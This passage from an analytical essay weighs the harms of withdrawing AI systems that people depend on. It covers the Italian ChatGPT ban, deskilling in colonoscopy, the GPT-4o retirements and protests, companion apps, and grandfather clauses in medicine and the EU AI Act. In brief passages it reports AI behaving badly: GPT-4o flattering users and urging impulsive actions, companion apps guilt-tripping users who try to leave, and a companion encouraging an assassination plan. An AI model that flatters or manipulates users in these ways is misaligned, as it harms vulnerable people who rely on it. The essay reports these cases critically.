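A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during four working days before the ban and four after it began. The study found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. In the first two business days of the ban, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, perhaps because they were no longer spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

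In a longer study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and beginners lost the most. This result and the earlier finding that beginners did better could both be right, although they seem to conflict, because Kreitmeir and Raschky saw the beginners' gain shrink after two days, and a few days is a short time in a software project.

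These results are more than three years old, and users would probably lose more from a similar ban today. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so few people could have become deeply dependent on it. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for writing code, and some Italians got round the ban with software that hid their location. A programmer who has since organised years of work around much more capable models could lose far more than 6.4%.

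### Outages and four days without chatbots

Outages also take a system away from everyone at once, though usually only for hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used them to study the stock market. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to follow the market sentiment that AI tools detect, and that this pattern disappeared during outages.

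Investors were clearly using ChatGPT, but the outages may not have harmed them. Someone who trades less for an afternoon may do no worse, and can return to the task when the service is restored.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. Most were students, and the others included a junior developer and an English teacher. Participants wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use a chatbot, and researchers interviewed them afterwards.

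The participants underestimated how long tasks would take. Some worked overtime, while others put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them. They also settled for lower quality. One graduate student stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to a professor. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought they would be a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot.

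Participants also said that they understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own, so counting only the delays would exaggerate the net loss. But they had volunteered and knew when they would get the chatbots back, so they could postpone the hardest tasks. Someone facing a permanent withdrawal would eventually have to do those tasks or give them up.

### Doctors' detection rates after using AI

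The strongest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

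The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports on a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A 6-point fall would mean that the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before they had AI. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so experience did not seem to protect them.

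But AI may not have caused the whole fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The patients whose doctors did not use AI may also have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could mean skilled doctors lose more of their ability, but an unusually high rate also tends to drop back by chance.

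The study is still the most important evidence on whether people can end up worse off than before they started using AI. If AI did cause the fall, a doctor who had used it and then lost it would be more likely to miss an adenoma than a doctor who had never used it. The nurses in the first hospital may have lost skill in a similar way, but ranking patients is a very different task, so the 6-point figure should not be applied to it.

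AI can also build skills. Bonabi and colleagues found that during the Italian ban, programmers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them learn. Someone who used a chatbot to learn a language may be better off after losing the chatbot than if they had never had it.

Other users never acquire a skill because they always have help. All ten participants in the diary study said that chatbots had hindered their learning. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and an undergraduate doubted that she could do a coding task without ChatGPT. She never had that skill, but she might well have learned it if chatbots had not existed. The comparison between losing a system and never having had one should include these missing skills, even though testing users before and after the withdrawal would not reveal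 them.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

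When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move important work, especially creative work, to another model. They had also said that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI thus recognised that these users relied on the model for their work and felt something close to attachment to it.

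After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it did not always get it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. For users who valued GPT-4o as a confidant, this partly withdrew the model from the conversations that probably mattered most to them.

OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. It said that newer models now had better personalities and more options for adjusting their warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But in a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. If the percentage counts people on free accounts, many of whom could not choose GPT-4o, it also understates the model's popularity among those who could.

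OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that businesses and educational institutions could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Organisations that depended on the model for work therefore had seven more weeks than individuals who were attached to it. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models, including 90 days for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

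### What the protests show

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed the protest against the first removal through 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and recorded the kinds of loss the posts described.

About 13% of the posts showed instrumental dependence. For example, one person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. About 27% showed relational attachment, often in the language of bereavement. Some users had named their chatbot and mourned it as an individual. These percentages include the 6.3% that showed both. About two-thirds of the posts showed neither.

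Many people also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used it. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice may have turned private complaints into a protest about rights. This is plausible, but someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to complaining about rights, so the two kinds of language would probably appear together to some extent whatever caused the protest.

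The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so the 27% figure for posts may not hold for protesters. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

The final removal led to an even larger protest. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, although OpenAI had given two weeks' notice this time. Notice gives people time to organise as well as prepare, so the size of a protest is a poor measure of whether the notice helped.

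Wu used an AI model to sort the posts by content. Of the 22,879 that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could give two reasons. They are provisional, since Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder.

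Even if every post were sorted correctly, the posts would not show how ordinary users felt. People who switched to GPT-5 without minding had no reason to post under #keep4o, and those who preferred it had even less reason to. Some people who were badly upset may have said nothing because they were embarrassed or did not use X. Instrumental users may also be under-represented, because someone who wants a tool for work can switch to another. The posts show that some people experienced each kind of loss, but not what share of GPT-4o's users did or how badly it affected them.

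### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters said that OpenAI's newer models were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o and on two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and another AI system scored each of the 2,100 replies.

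| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the other two changes were. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A user in danger who lost a companion they loved might therefore have been given one more likely to recognise that they needed help. The newer models were also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

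The test has serious limits. The first author founded the company that owns the scoring system, and nobody has yet compared the system's scores with those of human experts. The test used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o. The scripts did not change in response to the model's replies, so the test could not reproduce months of conversation with one person.

Even if the empathy scores are right, the protesters' loss may have been real. The scores are evidence against the claim that the newer models are less empathetic overall, but users can miss a particular model without believing that claim, just as someone can miss a friend's way of talking without thinking everyone else lacks empathy.

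### Companion apps that changed or closed

People had grieved for AI companions before GPT-4o. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play features. Lai describes a 2024 case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, who found that users experienced this as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. Users could still talk to a character with the same name, but some called it "lobotomised" or said it was like a stranger. Removing part of a system can therefore feel like losing all of it to users who valued that part.

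Months later, another companion app, Soulmate, shut down completely. Jaime Banks studied its users' responses in a 2024 paper. Some described the loss as a deletion, others as a departure or a death. People who thought of their companion as a set of ideas or data tried to recreate it on another service. Those who thought it existed only in Soulmate grieved for something they could not get back.

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked for such patterns across five Reddit forums. They used an AI model to pick out 86,551 posts that seemed to be about the end of a relationship with a chatbot, and analysed about 800 of them by hand. People who wrote about their companion as a person tended to express the most intense grief. Those who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion, and one described being addicted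 to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over.

If this is right, OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have made GPT-4o's February retirement harder to accept. The reversal gave people more time with the model, but it also taught them that a protest could bring it back. Nobody has tested whether it made the retirement harder. The evidence for the pattern itself is also mixed, because the paper's summary table lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response to final losses too.

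Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that people who chose to end the relationship themselves showed more closure. But people who choose to leave may already be less attached or readier to move on, so this does not prove that giving users control reduces grief. Leaving by choice can also hurt, as it did for one married man who deleted an app because he was spending too much time in its fantasy world. He wrote that he felt empty and broken afterwards.

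### How long the losses last

The measured losses at work seem moderate, but they all come from short interruptions. Italians got ChatGPT back after four weeks, and outages end much sooner, so neither case shows how well people would adapt to losing a system permanently. The diary study has the same limit because it ended after four days, just when some participants were starting to change how they worked.

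Almost all the evidence on grief is testimony. Wu found that posts about GPT-4o gradually declined after the final retirement, but people may have stopped posting because they gave up on the protest, not because they felt better. None of these studies measured the same users' wellbeing before a removal and again months later. A provider could do this by surveying a random sample of a model's users, including people who would never join a protest, before announcing its retirement.

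It is also not known how quickly a lost skill returns. The colonoscopy study could not show whether the Polish doctors would have recovered after giving up AI entirely, because they were still using it for some of their patients. The speed of recovery greatly affects how much harm withdrawing the triage tool would do. Suppose 100 older patients a month urgently need a doctor, and nurses who have just lost the tool rank one more of them too low each month than they did before the hospital bought it. If the nurses regain their skill steadily over six months, about three patients in total will be worse off than if the hospital had never had the tool. If they never regain it, 12 will be worse off every year.

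## Whether dependence is a reason against withdrawal

People who oppose withdrawing a system often argue that too many users now depend on it. Dependence does make many withdrawals more harmful. But the provider may have encouraged the dependence and profited from it, and sometimes the dependence is itself the harm. For example, if nurses lose a skill because a triage tool has been doing the work for them, their hospital has a stronger argument for keeping the tool after five years than it had after one.

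### Plans, expectations and losses

Ursin, who rejects the equivalence thesis, argues that stopping a treatment restricts a patient's freedom more than not starting it, because the patient "has attached further activities and life paths" to it. Suppose a new drug lets a woman with severe arthritis use her hands again, and she trains as a violin maker. If the health service stops paying for the drug, she loses her new career as well as the use of her hands. A woman with the same illness who never received the drug is in just as much pain but has no such career to lose. Similarly, a translator may have taken on twice as many clients because a chatbot writes the first drafts, and could lose those clients if the chatbot is withdrawn.

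A different argument starts from what the provider led people to expect. *Withdrawing or withholding treatments in health care rationing* (Strand, Sandman and colleagues, 2022) reports that critics of the thesis think withdrawing a treatment typically breaks a promise and a bond of trust. How much people may reasonably expect depends on what the provider told them. A company that sells a monthly subscription has promised a month of service, while one that advertises a companion who will always be there has invited users to expect much more, regardless of the small print. But an expectation only supports a claim to what was promised. Sam Altman's promise about GPT-4o, for example, entitled users to advance notice of its withdrawal, but not to continued access.

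The simplest argument is that if withdrawing a system would make people much worse off, that is a reason against withdrawing it, regardless of anyone's plans or the provider's promises. This argument applies very widely, but it does not favor existing users as such. Someone who has never used the system, and would gain as much from it as a current user would lose, has an equally strong claim. Existing users have a stronger claim only if losing the system would leave them worse off than if they had never had it, as it may when they have lost a skill or are grieving.

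### What the equivalence thesis leaves open

Wilkinson and colleagues reply to Ursin that if stopping a treatment frustrates more of a patient's goals than not starting it, other things are not equal, and the thesis doesn't apply. They add that Ursin's argument is irrelevant to many of the cases doctors disagree about, because starting treatment doesn't lead an infant or an unconscious adult on a ventilator to make plans. They also point out that all rationing frustrates somebody's plans. A patient the health service turns away loses opportunities too, and nobody has a right to demand a particular treatment from a public service.

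This reply saves the thesis but limits its practical significance. Most users of AI systems are conscious and make plans, so once a system has been in use for a year, other things will rarely be equal. Someone who accepts the thesis can therefore agree with Ursin about many AI withdrawals. But a user who objects to a withdrawal still has to identify a plan, skill or relationship it would damage, and the strength of the objection depends on how serious that damage is. Legion LegalTech's objection to losing Fable 5 after three days was weak for this reason.

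### When dependence is the harm

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that relationships with AI companions can be harmful because they have no natural end. Human relationships end when people move away, quarrel or die, but a companion can go on indefinitely, and its maker earns more if it does. Some users of the companion app Replika have said they felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting it. Knox and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that when users said goodbye, popular companion apps commonly made them feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something, or implied that they needed permission to leave. Someone who stays because of such tactics depends on the companion, but that dependence isn't evidence that the companion is good for them.

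Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely person might be better off with a manipulative companion than with none, but still worse off than with a responsibly designed one. In that case the best remedy is to change the companion. Designers could make it encourage more independence over time, or give its story a happy ending, as the makers of Tamagotchi virtual pets did when they let some pets find a partner and leave. Knox and colleagues also list vulnerability to a sudden shutdown among the harmful traits, so companions could harm users by ending abruptly as well as by never ending. They acknowledge that most of their causal claims are hypotheses for others to test.

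Many kinds of dependence, such as depending on glasses, are harmless. It matters whether someone would still want to depend on a system after thinking about its effects on their life. Knox and colleagues compare some AI companions to a cigarette offered to a smoker who wants one now but also wants to quit. Even when a dependence is harmful, ending it suddenly may be a mistake. Doctors often reduce a sedative gradually because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

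A further objection to counting dependence as a reason against withdrawal is that the provider helped to create it. Suppose a regulator wants to remove a companion app that gives dangerous advice, and the company replies, perhaps truthfully, that its users would be devastated. If this were a reason to leave the company alone, a company that worked hard to make its users attached would be safer from regulators than one that took care not to. The users' dependence gives them a claim against the company, for instance to a gradual ending at the company's expense, but doesn't give the company a right to keep running the app. The regulator should still consider the users' loss, because ignoring it in order to punish the company would punish innocent people.

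Protecting dependence would also strengthen companies' incentive to release products quickly and widely, before anyone has tested them properly. The number of users doesn't by itself justify protecting a product. Suppose withdrawal would do each user 3 units of harm and continued use would do 5. With 1,000 users, withdrawal prevents 5,000 units of harm and causes 3,000. With ten million users, both totals are 10,000 times as large, so withdrawal is still right. A large number of users can favour keeping a product only if the harm from continued use doesn't grow along with the benefits.

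### The case for retiring GPT-4o

There was a safety case for retiring GPT-4o, apart from the reasons OpenAI gave. In April 2025, the company rolled back an update that had made the model too flattering. Knox and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission that the updated model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". According to Wu, OpenAI later said GPT-5's safety improvements included a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o.

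Some families blame GPT-4o for deaths. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. In November, other plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits there, alleging that the model had contributed to four suicides and to delusions or breakdowns in other users. That month, OpenAI denied in a court filing that it had caused the boy's death and argued that he had misused the product. The complaints don't prove that the model caused these harms, and causation is especially hard to establish in such cases because someone who confides in a chatbot about suicide may already have been in great danger.

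Even if true, the allegations don't establish how many people GPT-4o harmed overall or how many it helped through a bad night, and nobody can count the people it helped. But OpenAI had newer models that, in Keeman and Keeman's test, were better at recognising a crisis, so it could retire GPT-4o without leaving users in distress with nothing. The safety case for retirement is therefore fairly strong. Safety is also a reason to retire the model carefully, because users with an unhealthy reliance on a model may be the ones most at risk when it disappears. Knox and colleagues suggest that suddenly losing a companion used for therapy or support could itself contribute to a suicide.

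The protests may also have made OpenAI and others more reluctant to change models that people love. Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that attachment makes later changes, including safety changes, harder politically and commercially, so companies and regulators have limited time to act. Naito collected 150 posts from the two days after GPT-4o's first removal, over 90% of them from X, and sorted them with the help of an AI model. Attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English posts (38%). Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But the sample is small, and English-speaking users of X may simply joke more about such things.

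According to its subtitle, the study is about acceptance of regulation, but Naito did not measure this. The posts were reactions to a company's decision about its own product, and nobody asked their writers, or a comparison group without any attachment, whether they would accept a safety rule. Naito's conclusion is still plausible, given that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. If it is right, companies should look for signs of attachment early and fix dangerous behaviour before many users are attached. Public resistance would make a later withdrawal harder to carry out without making it wrong.

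### What dependence can justify

Suppose a provider plans to retire a chatbot. A translator uses it for first drafts, and a widower talks to it every evening and considers it a friend. Many real users value a chatbot in both ways. Among the posts in Wu's study that defended GPT-4o by citing personalised help or a history of working together, 63% also cited trust or a continuing relationship. But the translator would lose a drafting tool and the widower would lose a companion, so the provider may owe them different things.

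The translator has a weak case for keeping the chatbot. Another one will probably do the job nearly as well after a few weeks of slower work, while the provider would have to pay to run the old one for years. The widower has a better case, because perhaps no other chatbot can comfort him. If the chatbot does him no harm, and he and others like him are willing to pay what it costs to run, the provider should have a good reason for refusing. Anthropic's decision to keep offering Claude Opus 3 to subscribers suggests that keeping an old model available can be feasible. But a company isn't obliged to run a model at a loss for decades because one man is attached to it. And if the chatbot is reinforcing delusions, his attachment makes the danger more urgent.

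Both have a good claim to a delay. The translator needs enough time to finish current jobs and test an alternative, perhaps two months, and would gain little from a third. The widower won't find an equal replacement however long he has, but a delay would let him save his conversations, tell his family and get used to the idea. His delay should end on a fixed date, because people who think they can still get a companion back often seem to keep trying. If the chatbot is dangerous, the provider should shorten the delay or restrict the chatbot in the meantime, unless stopping at once would be more dangerous.

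A substitute could replace almost everything the translator loses in a withdrawal, especially if the provider helps transfer saved instructions and past work. In health care, too, alternatives make withdrawals much easier to accept. A patient representative whom Strand and colleagues interviewed compared stopping a treatment without offering another to "throwing someone into an abyss". For the widower, a newer model given his old conversations might use his wife's name and still seem like an impostor. The provider should offer it to him but not tell him that it is the same friend. Many of GPT-4o's defenders were not looking for a replacement. Wu found that only about 2% of the posts with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them.

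The provider should refund both users for any service they have paid for and won't receive. It may owe the translator more if it broke a promise about notice or urged businesses to build their work around the model. Otherwise, the cost of switching tools is an ordinary business risk. Money can't replace the widower's friend, though it could pay for some counselling. But a company that had to pay every grieving user a large sum might keep a harmful chatbot running to avoid the bill. Companies could instead pay into a fund from the day they launch a companion, so that closing it would not trigger a new cost. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, insurance that would keep companions running if their maker could not.

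### Grandfather clauses in health care

A grandfather clause lets people keep something they already have while newcomers are refused it. *The ethics of grandfather clauses in healthcare resource allocation* (Wester, Gibson Rand and colleagues, 2021) examines how the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses such clauses. NICE advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to provide. When it decides against one, it automatically exempts patients who started the treatment before it published its guidance. Two patients with the same disease can therefore get different care because one saw a doctor a month earlier. Wester and colleagues consider the automatic exemption unfair, and think NICE should decide each time whether one is justified.

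Strand and colleagues interviewed eight doctors and six representatives of patient organisations in Sweden in 2020 and 2021 to find out why people resist taking treatments away. They asked about treatments that a health service stops funding because they cost too much for the good they do. The interviewees generally thought it wrong to take such a treatment from a patient it was helping. One doctor explained that doctors have already seen the benefit to an existing patient, whereas the benefit to a new one is hypothetical. Another interviewee said it would be unethical to make a patient "part of a budget". Doctors were especially unwilling to stop a drug for patients who had taken part in its trials, because those patients had made sacrifices for the research.

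The interviewees also held views that are hard to reconcile. They wanted national guidelines so that patients in every region would be treated alike, but also wanted doctors to be free to judge each case. They knew that continuing an expensive treatment for existing patients was unfair to others, but considered this the lesser problem. Strand and colleagues observe that this seems to imply that people who already have a treatment are worth more than people who don't. Fourteen interviews can't show how common such views are, but they help to explain them.

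The doctor's point about evidence is the best argument for some grandfather clauses, and it doesn't depend on who came first. Suppose a drug costs £20,000 a year and patients take it for up to two years. It helps one in four of them, and doctors can tell which one after the first year. Treating four new patients costs £80,000 in the first year and £20,000 in the second, when only the patient who benefits continues. That is £100,000 for two years of benefit, or £50,000 a year. Continuing to treat someone the drug is known to help costs £20,000 for each year of benefit. A health service willing to pay up to £30,000 for a year of benefit should refuse the new patients and keep treating the existing patient who benefits. This reasoning doesn't cover existing patients whom the drug isn't helping, though an automatic clause may protect them too.

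In their 2024 experiment, Strand and colleagues list critics' three main objections to grandfather clauses. One is that the clauses treat patients with the same medical needs differently. Defenders can reply that the patients are not alike if one has already benefited from the treatment or built a life around it. This is a good reply for the violin maker, but not for someone who began the treatment last week.

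Critics also object that under grandfather clauses, treatment is first come, first served, and early access often depends on luck, such as having a doctor who knew about a new drug. Defenders might answer that every queue favours people who arrive early, but most queues are fair because the people at the back are eventually served, and under a grandfather clause they are not.

The remaining objection is that the clauses waste money that could do more good elsewhere. Defenders can reply that the cost is temporary, because the number of exempt patients falls over time, and that taking treatments away may damage trust. Doctors in the Swedish interviews feared that patients would lose confidence in the health service. In *Withholding and withdrawing treatment for cost-effectiveness reasons*, Sandman and Liliemark (2019) find no strong reason to think that withdrawing a treatment on cost grounds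 is worse in itself than withholding it. They accept that withdrawing it may have somewhat worse consequences, given people's present attitudes, but judge that spending the money on cost-effective treatments does more good. They therefore conclude that the health service may withdraw the treatment from existing patients too.

Sandman and Liliemark conclude that doctors should warn patients who get early access to a treatment that they may lose it after a negative funding decision. The Swedish interviewees also thought that such agreements would make withdrawals easier. A clear warning greatly weakens the argument from expectations, since patients can't say that anyone led them to count on the treatment. It does less to weaken the other arguments. For example, even if the violin maker had known that her drug might be stopped, she might have had no better choice than to train while her hands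 worked.

### Gefitinib

In 2005, American regulators tried a more careful kind of grandfather clause. The cancer drug gefitinib had received accelerated approval in May 2003 for advanced lung cancer after other treatments had failed. It shrank tumours in about 10% of patients, and regulators hoped it would therefore help them live longer. According to FDA's *New Labeling and Distribution Program for Gefitinib (Iressa)*, a trial comparing gefitinib with a placebo in 1,692 patients found no significant survival benefit. Another trial, in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, found none either. By then the FDA had also approved Tarceva, a similar drug that did help patients with advanced lung cancer live longer.

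On 17 June 2005, the FDA restricted gefitinib to patients whose doctors believed they were benefiting from it or had benefited before. People in certain trials could also receive it, but other new patients could get it only by joining new research. The agency said it was not considering a full withdrawal, because further trials and analysis would determine the drug's future role.

The campaign group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to go further and return gefitinib to experimental status. It argued in its *Supplement to Petition to Ban Gefitinib (Iressa)* that patients might otherwise take the drug instead of the approved alternative, Tarceva. The restriction met most of this concern by steering new patients towards Tarceva, but it left a risk for existing patients whose doctors wrongly believed that gefitinib was working. Doctors could make this mistake because a tumour can grow slowly for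 a while even when a drug has no effect.

AstraZeneca, the manufacturer, withdrew gefitinib in the United States in 2011 after several trials had failed. The National Cancer Institute's *With FDA Approval, Gefitinib Returns to U.S. Market for Some Patients* reports that the FDA approved the drug again four years later, but only for patients whose tumours had particular mutations in a gene called EGFR. In a trial of 106 such patients, half had their tumours shrink. Many of the patients who seemed to be benefiting in 2005 may therefore have had these mutations, although their doctors had no approved test for them. The 2005 restriction let those patients continue taking the drug while researchers worked out whom it helped. This was better than an automatic exemption because patients had to have benefited from the drug, not just started it.

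### Grandfather clauses for AI systems

A provider can create a similar clause by closing a model to new users. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about emotional reliance, it could have limited GPT-4o to people who already used it, so that nobody new became attached. Instead, when it restored the model in August 2025, it gave access to paying ChatGPT users whether or not they had used GPT-4o before. New subscribers could have become attached to the model over the next six months, before OpenAI retired it.

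The gefitinib rule would be difficult to copy for a companion chatbot. No doctor checks whether each user is benefiting, and users with an unhealthy reliance on a chatbot may sincerely say that it helps them. The rule would be easier to copy for a tool like the one in the emergency department. A regulator could let hospitals keep the tool if their own records showed that it helped patients, and stop the vendor from selling it to other hospitals until there was better evidence. Cost is another difficulty, because a drug company can make fewer pills, but a provider must keep computers and staff ready for a hosted model even if only a few thousand people still use it.

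Article 111 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, contains a much broader grandfather clause. It exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Two identical triage tools could therefore face different rules if one vendor launched just before 2 December 2027 and the other just after. The clause does not cover practices that the Act bans outright.

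NICE's clause protects patients who have started a treatment, but Article 111 protects products, whether or not anyone depends on them. A tool that one clinic bought and rarely uses qualifies, as does one that a hundred hospitals rely on. Article 111 also gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards, since a significant design change would make the product subject to the new requirements. A vendor that discovered a serious fault might therefore prefer a small repair to a proper redesign.

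A longer deadline would address the best argument for Article 111 without a permanent exemption. The argument is that companies built these products under the old rules, and rebuilding them all at once would be expensive and could leave customers without tools they need. The Act already sets a longer deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if nobody redesigns them. A city that used a model like Rotterdam's would have a few years to bring it into line or replace it. It is hard to see why people assessed by a private company should wait indefinitely for the same protection.

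### When the harm falls on other people

Patients who stayed on gefitinib took the risk themselves and could hope to benefit. With a triage tool, nurses and managers depend on the software, but patients bear the risk of being ranked too low. If the vendor stops selling the tool but lets existing hospitals keep it, patients elsewhere are safe, while the older patients whose cases prompted the concern are still exposed. They have as strong a claim to a safe ranking as patients at a hospital that never bought the tool, however familiar the staff are with the software.

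Likewise, a user's attachment to an AI system, however strong, gives nobody else a reason to accept the danger it poses. Knox and colleagues mention a man whose AI companion encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. A grandfather clause is defensible only when the people it exempts also bear most of the risk, or when the people at risk have good reason to agree to it.

Dependence may sometimes give patients a reason against withdrawal. Suppose an audit finds that the triage tool ranks 45 of every 1,000 urgent older patients too low. Nurses would have ranked 40 too low before the hospital bought the tool, but they are out of practice and would now rank 50 too low. Removing the tool today would harm five more patients in every 1,000. If the nurses can regain their skill steadily over six months by practising on cases without seeing the tool's rankings, they will be as good as the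 tool after three months and better after that. The hospital should start the practice now and remove the tool in about three months, when the delay would no longer protect patients.

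## Setting the terms of withdrawal in advance and carrying it out

The first hospital would decide about its triage tool much more easily if its managers had agreed, before buying it, on what would make them stop using it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend this kind of agreement to doctors who find it hard to withdraw treatment. In a conditional offer of treatment, the doctor states at the start what the treatment should achieve and which events, or triggers, would be reasons to stop. The treatment continues only if the patient makes measurable progress within a set period and no trigger occurs. In a defined treatment period, the treatment ends on a fixed date unless someone actively decides to renew it.

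### Agreeing to stop before starting

Normally, a treatment continues until somebody makes a case against it. Under a conditional offer, a doctor who finds no evidence of progress by the agreed date has to stop, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. If a trigger occurs, a critic has to show only that it occurred, because everyone has already agreed what should follow. Delay and disagreement therefore no longer keep a treatment going. Stopping on a preset date is still an act of withdrawal rather than a mere omission, just as it would be if a timer switched off a ventilator.

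An agreement also weakens claims of reliance. Theo's parents would have had less to complain about if the health service had told them at the start that he would get the drug only while he met its criteria. In the 2025 survey by Strand and colleagues, participants broadly accepted only prior agreement as a ground for withdrawing treatment. People who knew the terms can still suffer from a withdrawal, but an end date may reduce what they lose. A hospital that might have to give up its triage tool in a year has a reason to keep its nurses practised at triage.

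Such agreements have limits. Paula's parents had almost no time to think before she was born, so any terms they accepted then would have carried little weight. A contract can settle what the hospital and the vendor owe each other, but it can't show that the patients in the waiting room accept the risk, because they haven't agreed to anything.

### Permission that expires or can be revoked

A hospital can copy the defined treatment period by buying a one-year licence, and a regulator by approving a tool for a year. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme, in which each high-risk system would need a digital certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check automatically. Each certificate would cover one system for one purpose and have an expiry date. An authority could revoke it after a serious incident, or if the evidence behind it proved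 wrong or incomplete, the system changed too much, or regulators raised their standards. Insurers could refuse to cover a system without a certificate.

To get a certificate, a system would have to reach a minimum score out of 100 on each of five measures: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Suppose every minimum is 70, and the triage tool scores 90, 85, 80, 60 and 75. It fails because of the 60 for human control, even though its average is 78. Separate minimums stop a very accurate system from making up for the lack of a reliable off switch. Where safety is at stake, even a 74 would fail if its confidence interval extended down to 66. But Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily unless that scale were reversed.

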